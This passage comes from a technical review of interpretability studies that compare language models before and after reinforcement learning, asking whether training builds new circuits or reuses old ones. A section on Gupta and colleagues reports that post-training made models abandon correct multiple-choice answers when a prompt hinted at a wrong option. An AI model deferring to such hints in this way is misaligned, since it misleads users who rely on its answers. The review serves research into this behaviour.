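A tool can be useful for finding new circuits even if it is nearly useless for showing that there are none. If the weakest tool, with 30% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, finds nothing, people who disagreed before the test will disagree almost as much afterwards. If its sensitivity were also 10%, a null result would change nothing. But a positive result from the 30% tool would raise a 50% probability of a new circuit to 75%.

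Several null results help only if their errors are independent. Five independent null results at 30% sensitivity would lower the probability of a new circuit from 50% to about 22%. But if all five studies use dictionaries trained on the earlier model, they may all miss the same circuits. In the worst case, the last four add nothing and the probability stays at 44%, where the first left it. Using a method that misses different circuits is therefore more valuable than repeating a search on more models or prompts.

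The 30% is only an illustration. Some evidence about sensitivity comes from easier settings. On artificial data, most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered less than 10% of the known features. Delta-Crosscoder, by contrast, found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten model organisms. If its true success rate were 74%, it would have a 5% chance of succeeding all ten times, so its sensitivity to changes of that kind is probably higher than 74%.

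Neither figure applies directly to circuits built by RL. The artificial data contained no computation, and the organisms' narrow training left unusually clear traces, some of which may have been old features that became more active. Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score measures how well it finds changes in behaviour, but the argument about RL depends on how well it finds new circuits.

The studies cited here for reuse don't measure how often their methods would detect a new circuit. Wang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Anthropic examined real changes in trained models, but did not plant a known new circuit to test this. Singhal and Kumar came closer by planting a behaviour with RL, but one model organism can't provide a detection rate. A single rate would also not be enough, because a tool might detect a large circuit that is always active and miss one that matters on only a few tokens.

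To measure a tool's sensitivity properly, researchers need examples in which RL is known to have built a new circuit, which is hard to establish without already having a reliable tool. Generating their own training data helps with only part of the problem, since Abdulsalam and colleagues could identify new steps in their transformer's answers but not the circuits behind them.

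## What do comparisons before and after reinforcement learning report?

Several teams have compared language models before and after RL, and their main results seem to conflict. One team reports new attention heads, another finds that RL mostly preserves the old circuit, and a third finds no change in the concepts a model represents. The teams count different things as new, which explains much of the conflict. Random variation between training runs may explain some of the rest, since no team reports repeating its RL training with different random seeds.

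### New heads or preserved heads?

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that join a model's reasoning circuit during post-training. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the starting model and trained copies of it with SFT or GRPO. They also examined an existing Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. For each model, they ran attribution patching with integrated gradients on AIME 2024 problems, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, and then removed the weaker ones. They called a head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's 56-head circuit.

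| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| SFT on written solutions | 34 |
| GRPO on the same set of problems | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and almost all of them stayed. During GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell roughly with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training tries out heads and keeps those that help. They call the heads novel but conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways rather than building entirely new ones. These statements are compatible if "novel" means a head joined the circuit, not that it computes something new.

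Differences between the prompts may explain some of the emergent heads. The starting model's prompts included openings typical of its own answers, such as "To determine the", while the reasoning models' prompts included openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that responds to informal reasoning could enter the circuit for this reason. Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which can either reason at length or answer directly. Switching off its thinking mode brought many more heads into the circuit although the weights were the same, so the method can find extra heads even when no training has taken place.

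Circuits can also differ between runs on an unchanged model. When Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts and compared pairs of the resulting circuits, about 28% of the edges in one were typically missing from the other. If heads varied as much, a second 56-head circuit for the same model would contain about 16 "new" heads, close to the 19 and 20 found after GRPO. Heads probably vary less than edges, but Park and colleagues don't report a second run on the starting model, which would show how much less.

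Their interventions don't clearly distinguish the emergent heads from the old ones. In the smaller distilled model, switching off five to ten emergent heads lowered accuracy on the AMC mathematics competition from 66.2% to 59.0%. Switching off heads found only in the starting model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0%. In a larger distilled model, switching off emergent heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40% to 53.3%.

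The researchers tested the heads that supposedly emerged during GRPO by changing the strength of the same heads in the starting model. Multiplying the output of one early group by 1.3 raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 56% to 60%, but halving the output raised accuracy further, to 63%. Halving it also lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four of the 30 problems to one. Since weakening these heads changed the starting model's scores, they probably already had some effect before GRPO, even though they weren't in the starting model's circuit.

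Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, counted the old heads that remained after training. They wanted to know why RL often damages a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and searched for the heads that affect its answers to chemistry questions. Their method pairs each prompt with an altered version, for example one that names a different molecule, and learns a number m between 0 and 1 for each head:

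output used = (1 − m) × output on the original prompt + m × output on the altered prompt

The method looks for values of m that make the model give the answer that fits the alteration, with a penalty for using many heads. It gradually pushes each m towards 0 or 1, and the heads that end near 1 form the circuit. The original model's circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads, compared with about 265 after SFT and 296 after RL. The SFT circuit contained 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the RL circuit contained 68%.

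Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit includes about half of the model's heads. A random set the size of RL's circuit (296 heads) would contain about 51% of the original circuit on average, and one the size of SFT's (265 heads) would contain 46%. The overlap was therefore 17 percentage points above chance after RL and only 6 points above chance after SFT. RL's circuit was still closer to the original, but it is unclear how much either method changed the model. RL's 68% would mean almost no detectable change if two searches on the unchanged model agreed on only 70% of heads, but a large change if they agreed on 95%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report this comparison.

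About 202 of the 296 heads in the RL circuit were already in the original circuit, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues emphasise these. The same result could also be reported as the appearance of about 94 new heads, which Park and colleagues would call emergent.

It is also uncertain whether RL preserved the old heads or recovered them. According to the methods section, RL started from the SFT model, but the plots of circuit retention show both SFT and RL starting from the complete original circuit. In the runs that learned the science task best, retention after RL rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second passes through the data. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL can restore disrupted parts of a circuit, but a rise this small could also come from variation in the search.

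They found that RL changed the model's output probabilities more than SFT did, even though RL preserved more of the original heads and earlier abilities. This counts against using the change in a model's outputs to estimate the change in its circuits. But they didn't test whether the RL model kept its abilities because it kept those heads, for example by restoring the lost heads in the SFT model.

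### Stronger connections after online RL

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measured the strength of every edge, which avoids the cutoff needed to count heads. It compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The earlier model in each pair had gone through SFT, and the later one had then received GRPO (two pairs), PPO (one) or DPO (one). GRPO and PPO are online methods, which means the model learns from answers it writes during training.

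The researchers used only mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length. They treated each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component, then used attribution patching to estimate how removing each edge between components would affect the model's loss on its own answer.

They summarised the scores by intensity, which is their average size; entropy, which is higher when the sizes are more varied; and kurtosis, which is higher when a few edges have much more extreme scores than the rest. The table gives results for GSM8K, using the longest part of the answer they could analyse for each pair.

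| Models and training | Change in intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +13% | 0.137 to 0.323 | 402 to 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | +20% | 0.169 to 0.266 | 316 to 218 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | +15% | 0.160 to 0.264 | 766 to 560 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −1% | 0.114 to 0.128 | 781 to 673 |

Online RL showed a similar pattern on two other sets of problems, with some exceptions when the researchers analysed only the start of each answer. After DPO, intensity did not rise consistently, and on one of the other sets entropy fell at three of the four lengths tested. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, arguing that online RL exposes the model to many different solutions, which strengthens pathways that SFT left almost unused, while DPO learns from a more limited set of answers. But only one pair of models used DPO, and that pair came from a different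 family and had different training data, so the algorithm may not be the cause.

An edge score can also rise without any change in the components it connects, because the score includes a gradient that depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives the token it wrote a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.1. If the probability is 0.8, the gradient is −0.2, and every edge that affects this logit directly gets twice the score, even if the sending components' outputs are identical. RL often changes a model's confidence, so intensity alone can't show that a pathway became stronger. Kurtosis would stay the same if all the scores doubled, so a change in kurtosis is harder to attribute to confidence alone, but kurtosis also fell after DPO.

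To test whether the internal changes caused the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures make the model's choice of tokens more random. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% at a temperature of 0.6 but stalled at about 36.5% at 1.0. The measures of intensity and entropy also peaked higher at 0.6. The researchers take this as support for a causal link. But temperature affects everything the model learns, so better training could have raised both accuracy and the edge measures without one causing the other. Testing the link would require changing the edges directly.

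The study also can't count new connections, because every edge has a score in both models.

### Features after training on the same problems

Comparing RL with SFT works best if the two training runs are otherwise alike. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, researchers tried to match them by training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They used crosscoders with an L1 penalty to compare features at each model's middle layer. Each feature has one vector per model, and its score is the length of the tuned model's vector divided by the sum of both lengths. A shared feature scores 0.5, and a score of 0.8 means the tuned model's vector is four times as long as the other.

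Most features scored close to 0.5 after either method. SFT produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, while GRPO produced very few at either extreme. The researchers found the same contrast with a crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and GRPO models together, and when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that GRPO largely preserves the base model's features.

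L1 crosscoders tend to overcount new features, so this bias is unlikely to explain why they found so few after GRPO. But the crosscoders learned from web text and from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so they could have missed features that the GRPO model uses mainly in its own solutions.

The contrast with SFT is also harder to interpret because only the problems were the same. The SFT models imitated solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whereas the GRPO models learned from their own attempts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT changed far fewer weights when a model trained on its own correct answers. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the GRPO runs. Some of the extra features could therefore come from imitating another model's style or from larger updates.

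The researchers also listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each of five checkpoints. The lists overlapped heavily during SFT but hardly at all between successive GRPO checkpoints until late in training, which they describe as continuing feature turnover under RL. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere that features from separately trained crosscoders don't necessarily correspond. The overlap during SFT suggests that their crosscoders can find the same features when some are strongly specific to one model. After GRPO, almost all the scores were close to 0.5, so small random differences could determine which features made the top 50.

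Their most direct evidence for reuse comes from interventions. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics but also did better on most of the other tests, such as science and commonsense questions. The researchers took questions that the GRPO model answered correctly and the base model did not, then looked for features that were more active in the GRPO model at the last token. They kept the features that met their threshold on all five tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the GRPO version of Qwen3-4B fail 14% to 46% of these questions. Amplifying them in the base model made it answer 21% to 38% correctly. The interventions also had effects on two tests that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

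The researchers conclude that the base model already has the relevant circuitry but doesn't normally activate it. Their selection of questions weakens this conclusion. They used only questions that the GRPO model got right and the base model got wrong, so any disruption could only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the base model's. On OpenBookQA, a four-option test, a base model that abandoned its wrong answer and chose randomly from the other three would be right a third of the time. Amplifying the features in Qwen3-4B's base model produced a score of 36%. The largest gain, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B on another four-option test, is too big to be explained by random guessing, but the researchers don't report what happens when they amplify random features.

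Some of these features may also control the form of the answer. Qwen3-4B's base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give on five-option questions, and 50.5% after GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before GRPO and 76.1% after it. The smaller model may have known many of the answers but been unable to give them in the form the test required. If so, GRPO still reused features the base model already had, but not a circuit for general reasoning.

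### Tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, chose a game with only 5,478 legal positions, so they could list them all and calculate the best moves. They used GRPO to train three small models, two from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama 3.2. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to choose a best move about 73% of the time when the prompt described the board in words. Untrained models scored at most 8%, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the required format.

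To find out what the models represented, they trained probes on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began writing its reasoning. The table shows results for the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Property of the board | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
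| Pattern in a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Same board after rotation or reflection | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first two scores could not rise, because they were already perfect. Those with room to improve barely changed. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL neither adds nor removes information about concepts, but changes which features dominate. They measured dominance with SAEs trained on ordinary text. They reduced the SAEs' reconstructions of the boards to a two-dimensional map, then calculated how well each property separated the boards along its main axis:

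F = variation between groups ÷ variation within groups

In layer 12, F fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it is during GRPO, and rose from 274 to 2,330 for the stage of the game. F for the strategic situation more than doubled, from 82 to 194, but stayed low.

These values may be less stable than the probe scores. In the trained model, F for the stage of the game was 2,330 in layer 12, 412 in layer 13 and 1,278 in layer 14. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so these large jumps suggest that the mapping method, t-SNE, affects the result. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close together, and can arrange the groups differently from one run to the next.

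The dominant feature also didn't seem to determine the move. When Nagar and Tan steered the model along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was, its output stayed the same, although random directions of equal size disrupted it. They then took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced one board's activation at the answer position with the other's. When they did this in layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. The same replacement had no effect in layers 13, 17 and 21. Researchers who look for the features that change most could therefore miss those with the greatest effect on the decision.

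These patches show where the trained model's decision can be changed, but not whether RL created the computation leading to those points. Researchers would have to apply the same patches to the starting model and compare the results to find out.

The model became much better at choosing moves while the probe for strategic situations stayed the same, so the improvement must involve something this probe doesn't measure. The change could occur while the model writes its reasoning. For example, a threat detector that becomes active only when the model writes about the top row would not affect a probe at the last token of the prompt. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this limitation. They also examined only eleven of the 28 layers, seven properties, and checkpoints saved every 300 steps. They varied the starting model and the training data, but not the training seed. Their results are good evidence that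 GRPO didn't make strategic information easier to read at the points they measured, but don't rule out that it did so elsewhere.

### Directions that carry over, and a partial explanation

The same method can find more change in one behaviour than in another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (April 2025), Du, Li and colleagues compared base and post-trained models using directions in their activations. The direction that separated true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and steering with the base model's direction also worked in the post-trained model. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed more and transferred poorly.

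The truthfulness result suggests that post-training reused an existing representation. For refusal, post-training may have created a new representation, rotated an old one, or connected an existing representation of harm to refusal for the first time. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show what RL contributed to either result.

An earlier study of DPO shows that a causal test can support an explanation that covers only part of a change. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how DPO made GPT-2 medium less toxic. They found that DPO barely changed the weights of MLP neurons that promoted toxic words, but shifted the model's activations so that these neurons were less active. Strengthening the neurons' response made the model toxic again, which supported their view that DPO had bypassed the mechanism without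 removing it.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from the toxic neurons. The original finding about these neurons was real, but they accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction across four models. Most of it came from small changes in activation spread over many other MLP neurons.

A similar measurement would help with the RL studies. The experiment that set features to zero comes closest, since it measured how many of the GRPO model's additional correct answers disappeared. But without a comparison with random features, we can't tell how much of that loss was due to those particular features and how much to general disruption of the model.

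### One change, five descriptions

The main findings of the five RL studies could all describe a single change. Suppose a model already has the mismatch detector and restart component from the arithmetic example, and RL strengthens the connection between them. A head in the restart component might then pass the cutoff for the circuit, so Park and colleagues would call it emergent. The detector's heads would stay in the circuit, so Rojas Nunez and colleagues would count them as preserved. Zhang and colleagues would give the edge between the components a higher score. A crosscoder would classify both features as shared, and a probe like the ones Nagar and Tan used would read the mismatch equally well before and after RL.

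The results could be the same if the connection had been absent before RL, in which case the change would be recombination. If RL had built the detector itself, a crosscoder or probe could in principle find it, but only if it was active in the layers and on the text the researchers examined. The last column of the table therefore contains no complete exclusions.

| Study | What would count as new | Repeated over training seeds? | Tested causation? | Hypotheses excluded |
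|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A head that joins the circuit | Not reported | Partly: switched off heads after distillation and SFT, but only rescaled GRPO heads in the starting model | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | No category for new edges; measures their strength and variety | Not reported | Indirectly, by changing the sampling temperature | None |
| *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* | A feature with a much longer vector in the tuned model | Not reported | Yes, but with no reported control using random features | None |
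| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | A head outside the original circuit, though the study emphasises preserved heads | Not reported | Partly: tested the effect of heads on answers, but not whether preserving them prevents forgetting | None |
| Nagar and Tan | Information that a probe can read only after training | No | Yes, using patches with controls, but not to test what RL built | None overall; evidence against clearer strategic information at the points measured |

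## What does moving parts between checkpoints show?

Feature lists and circuit diagrams from before and after RL can differ because the model changed or because the tool produced a different description the second time. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by copying something, such as a few weights or an attention pattern, from one checkpoint into the other and measuring whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose an earlier checkpoint starts writing "Wait" as often as a later one when researchers copy in the later one's attention patterns in a few layers. This would show that those patterns can produce the difference in behaviour, without anyone having to label a feature or choose a cutoff for an edge.

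In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of patching to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy at remembering which of seven boxes held an object from 66% to 82%. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model that reached 72% to 73% when they ran it alone in the fine-tuned versions. They then gave both models the same prompt and replaced the outputs of some of the base model's heads with those from the fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name was alone enough to raise the base model to the fine-tuned level. They conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism. But the output of these heads largely contains the answer, so the patch might have worked even if the fine-tuned model had located the object in a new way. None of the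 models had received RL on the task.

### Following a hint

Gupta and colleagues applied the approach to successive stages of post-training, including RL. They studied the behaviour described in the first section, in which a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. Besides a user's suggestion, the hint could be a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an earlier example with the wrong label. They measured the effect as

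susceptibility = probability of the wrong option with the hint − its probability without the hint

This captures small shifts as well as changed answers.

One experiment tested whether post-training had built the heads that lead the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B to choose a suggested wrong option. It copied the base model's query and output weights into three heads that attend strongly to the letter of the suggested option and three others whose outputs have a large effect on the answer. If SFT had produced the habit by changing those weights, the copy should have removed it. The model chose the suggested wrong option on 81% to 82% of the test prompts after the copy, compared with 80% before. A similar test on Gemma-2-2b also had little effect.

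To check that copying weights can affect behaviour at all, Gupta and colleagues also copied them in the other direction. Copying the first twelve layers of the SFT model into the base model raised how often it followed hints in chat format from 21% to 90%. This is a weak check on the main result, because twelve whole layers contain far more weights than the query and output weights of six heads. A copied head also still receives its input from the rest of the aligned model, so training could have changed what reaches these heads. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified.

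Fine-tuning the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints also made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as the SFT model. Patching eight heads that the researchers had found in another tuned Llama model reversed 54% to 73% of these fine-tuned models' switches to the wrong option. So few unrelated examples seem unlikely to have taught a new circuit for hints, so this is fairly good evidence that SFT activates an existing circuit in a new format.

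For RL, the researchers compared DPO checkpoints with the final checkpoints trained from them, in Tulu-3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo-2 at 7, 13 and 32 billion. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the rises, ranging from 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points, remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The exception was the 70B Tulu model, where susceptibility fell by 0.1 points. RL had changed that model's weights 45 times less, relative to their size, than the 8B model's, so this result is weak evidence of what more RL would do to a model of that size.

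These tests show that the behaviour changed between the published checkpoints. Each pipeline had only one RL run at each size, so the tests can't show how much another run would differ. The training recipe also matters a lot. Meta's instruction-tuned model starts from the same base as Tulu-3-8B but was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tulu model.

### The fraction moved

Gupta and colleagues then looked for where the change acts. They ran the same prompt through the DPO and RL checkpoints and recorded the attention patterns. Next, they ran one checkpoint again with the other's patterns in six middle layers, for every head and every token. Everything else came from the receiving checkpoint's own weights. They summarised the result as M, the fraction of the difference that the swap moves:

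M = (susceptibility after the swap − susceptibility before it) ÷ (donor's susceptibility − susceptibility before the swap)

The donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns, and M is the fraction of the susceptibility gap between the two checkpoints that the swap closes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.20 and the RL checkpoint 0.26. If the DPO checkpoint rises to 0.242 with the RL checkpoint's patterns, M is 0.042 ÷ 0.06 = 0.7. If the RL checkpoint falls to 0.218 with the DPO checkpoint's patterns, M is again −0.042 ÷ −0.06 = 0.7. An M of 1 means the receiving checkpoint reaches the donor's level, and a negative M means the swap moved it further away.

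M is sensitive to small errors when the two checkpoints have similar susceptibility. In this example, an error of 0.01 in the susceptibility after the swap would change M by about 0.17. The real differences were also small, and the swap tests used only 57 questions for Tulu-3-8B and 54 for OLMo-2-7B.

For hints in which the user suggests an answer, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu's two directions, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo's. All the confidence intervals excluded zero. The models still answered correctly without the hint, so the swap had not simply disrupted them. The swap also moved 48% to 78% of the difference for two other types of hint, in the three cases where the difference was measurable.

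Swapping almost any six layers might have had the same effect, so the researchers also tried other sets of layers. They decided in advance that the middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set. Tulu failed this test because two of its random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the attention head with the strongest effect on the final answer.

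The researchers then specified a second round of controls, which excluded layer 17 and the other layers they had linked to the circuit. They drew 20 random sets for each pipeline and tested each in both directions. All 80 values of M were between −0.3 and 0.3, the range they had chosen to count as no transfer. This supports a weaker claim than the original one. The difference can transfer through the middle layers or through layer 17, and it did not transfer through the other layers tested. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used for the second round, so a different set of questions would give a cleaner test.

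Swapping layer 17 alone gave M values of 0.68 and 0.64 in Tulu, and swapping it together with the middle layers gave 0.88 and 0.89. Values of M from different places therefore can't simply be added together, or the combined swap would have overshot the donor by about 40%. One likely reason is that both places are on the same route, so the attention pattern at layer 17 already reflects much of what changed in the layers before it.

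Other results fit the proposed circuit less well. When the researchers swapped only the layers with the heads that attend to the suggested letter, Tulu moved away from the donor (M of about −0.28), while OLMo moved about halfway towards it. They list thirteen rules they had set in advance that their results did not meet, including the one above. Their log of these rules has no external timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates, but such a long list of failures makes selective reporting less likely.

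### Why did the attention change?

M can show where two checkpoints differ, but not how the difference arose. An attention pattern depends on the query and key weights in its layer and on everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Suppose RL had built the arithmetic example's mismatch detector in layer 8, and heads in layer 12 now attended to wrong totals because of it. Moving the layer-12 patterns into the earlier checkpoint would carry over the effect of the detector but not the detector itself, so M could be close to 1 even though the mechanism was new.

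Gupta and colleagues narrowed this down somewhat by swapping queries, keys and values separately. Swapping queries alone moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo and 46% to 50% in Tulu. This broadly fits Rajani and colleagues' finding that GRPO changed query and key weights most. However, a query can change because its weights changed or because its input did. Moving the query weights themselves between the DPO and RL checkpoints would help to separate these explanations. The weight copies described above don't provide this test because they compared base models with SFT and other tuned models.

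The base models provide more direct evidence for reuse. The researchers multiplied the middle layers' attention to the hint by factors from zero to four and measured susceptibility in plain text. In Llama-3.1-8B, susceptibility rose at every step, from 0.05 to 0.23. In OLMo's base model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.34, then fell slightly to 0.32 at the highest setting. The connection from attention in these layers to the answer therefore existed before post-training, and strengthening that attention has the same kind of effect as the RL stage. It is still unknown whether RL strengthened the attention through an old signal or a new one.

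It is also uncertain whether other behaviours change in the same way. The circuit matters much less when models answer in their own words. Patching it reversed 16% of hint-induced errors in Gemma-2-2b, compared with at most 7% for random heads, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did barely better than random heads. This RL was also probably not intended to teach models to follow hints. A side effect may be especially likely to come from old parts, because training does not reward building new ones for it. A skill that earns reward directly, such as finding errors in a long proof, could develop differently.

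### Rebuilding a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied mathematical reasoning instead. They tried to match the performance of "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length, by steering the corresponding base models. They argue that if this works, the base model already had the necessary skills and training mostly taught it when to use them. The version presented at ICML 2026 covers nine pairs of models. Four of the thinking models were trained by applying RL directly to the base model, four by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and one by SFT followed by RL.

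The researchers first sorted the thinking model's reasoning into categories. They had it answer about 12,000 questions, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained a small SAE on the averages. The SAE had at most 50 features, so each feature works roughly like a category of sentence. Another language model then named the categories, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations". In a test on one model, five SAEs with different random starting points shared an average of 93% of their features, far more than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for two large SAEs.

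Next, they trained one steering vector per category. The base model read solutions written by the thinking model, and the researchers marked every token where its first choice differed from the token the thinking model had written. The SAE assigned each of these disagreements to a category, based on the thinking model's activations. Training then adjusted the vectors to make the base model predict the thinking model's token. A small neural network decided how strongly to apply them:

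change to the base model's activation = strength computed from that activation × vector for the category

When the combined system, called a hybrid, answers a new question, the base model writes the answer and the thinking model processes the same text. At selected points where the two models disagree, the SAE uses the thinking model's activations to choose a category, and the system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. In the four RL pairs, the system added a vector on only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

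Venhoff and colleagues measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed, which has the same form as M:

gap recovered = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) ÷ (thinking model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

A negative value means that steering lowered the base model's accuracy.

| Training of the thinking model | Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | 1,000 other MATH problems |
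|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| RL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| RL | Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
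| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen2.5-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* summarises this in its abstract as roughly 76% recovered for RL and 11% for SFT. The RL figures in the table average 76%. The four imitation pairs average about 8%, or 11% if the mixed pair is included. The contrast is large either way, and the researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones.

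The 32B pairs give the fairest comparison because both kinds of training started from the same model. That base model solved 61% of MATH500, and both thinking models solved about 96% to 98%. Steering brought the base model to 82% with vectors trained for the RL model, but only to 66% with vectors trained for the imitation model. The gap to close was about the same size in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A model trained on its own attempts may keep writing much like its base model, which would make its tokens easier to reproduce. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the low recovery after imitation could reflect limits in how they trained the vectors.

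### How much of the gap is reasoning?

The size of the gap depends partly on the prompts the researchers used. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the thinking model also received instructions to reason step by step and on how to present its answer. The researchers kept the base model's prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. As a result, they may be crediting the vectors with changes that a better prompt would have produced.

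Qwen2.5-32B solved about 70% of GSM8K problems in the ICML version of the study and 92.6% in the first version, from 2025. With an RL-trained partner, the hybrid in the ICML version reached 95.5%. The setups differ, so an exact comparison is impossible, but much of the improvement from 70% may have come from abilities the base model can show without steering.

Recovery for the same pair can also differ greatly between versions of the paper. For Llama-3.1-8B and its imitation-trained partner, it was 56% on GSM8K in the first version and −3% in the ICML version. The first version also concluded that thinking models learn when to use old skills, but it used mostly imitation-trained models. The ICML version uses these models as its examples of training that adds something new.

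The categories suggest that some of the improvement is in presentation. In the smallest RL pair, 32% of the steered tokens on GSM8K belonged to a category for declaring the final answer. The larger RL pairs mostly used categories for calculation and planning. These results are still compatible with reuse, but they are weaker evidence about more complex habits, such as checking and backtracking, which people usually have in mind when they ask whether RL creates new reasoning.

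### Can steering add a computation?

Researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifiers of existing features, as *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) observes. If that were always true, successful steering would prove that the mechanism already existed. But a constant vector can also make a model compute something it never computed before. Take an MLP unit with the output

ReLU(a + b − 5)

where a is 1 if the text contains a sum and b is 1 if it expresses doubt, and both are otherwise 0. The unit is never active, because a and b add up to at most 2. A steering vector that raises its input by 4 changes the output to

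ReLU(a + b − 1)

Now the unit is active only when the text expresses doubt about a sum. The weights for a and b were already there, but no prompt had made the unit combine them. The steered model has a new mechanism by the function criterion from the first section. Real vectors affect thousands of units at once, and training searches for whatever combination of effects lowers the loss.

A vector can also bring in information from the model it was trained on. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original model with a vector, its answers endorsed baking cakes at 450°F, a claim that presumably came from the vector rather than the original model.

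*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how training an intervention can exaggerate its effect. It studies methods that learn which part of an activation to copy from one prompt's run into another's. On a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction, just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. This is possible because the remaining directions pull the answer back. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole contributes 1 and the learned direction contributes 3, the rest must contribute about −2.

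Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the method but trained it to match the effect the network itself produces. With the usual objective, which rewards larger effects, the method even found strong directions at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors with the same general kind of objective and constrained them less, since the vectors did not have to come from any activation the base model had produced.

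Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on two of the RL pairs, for which the full system recovered about 77% of the gap.

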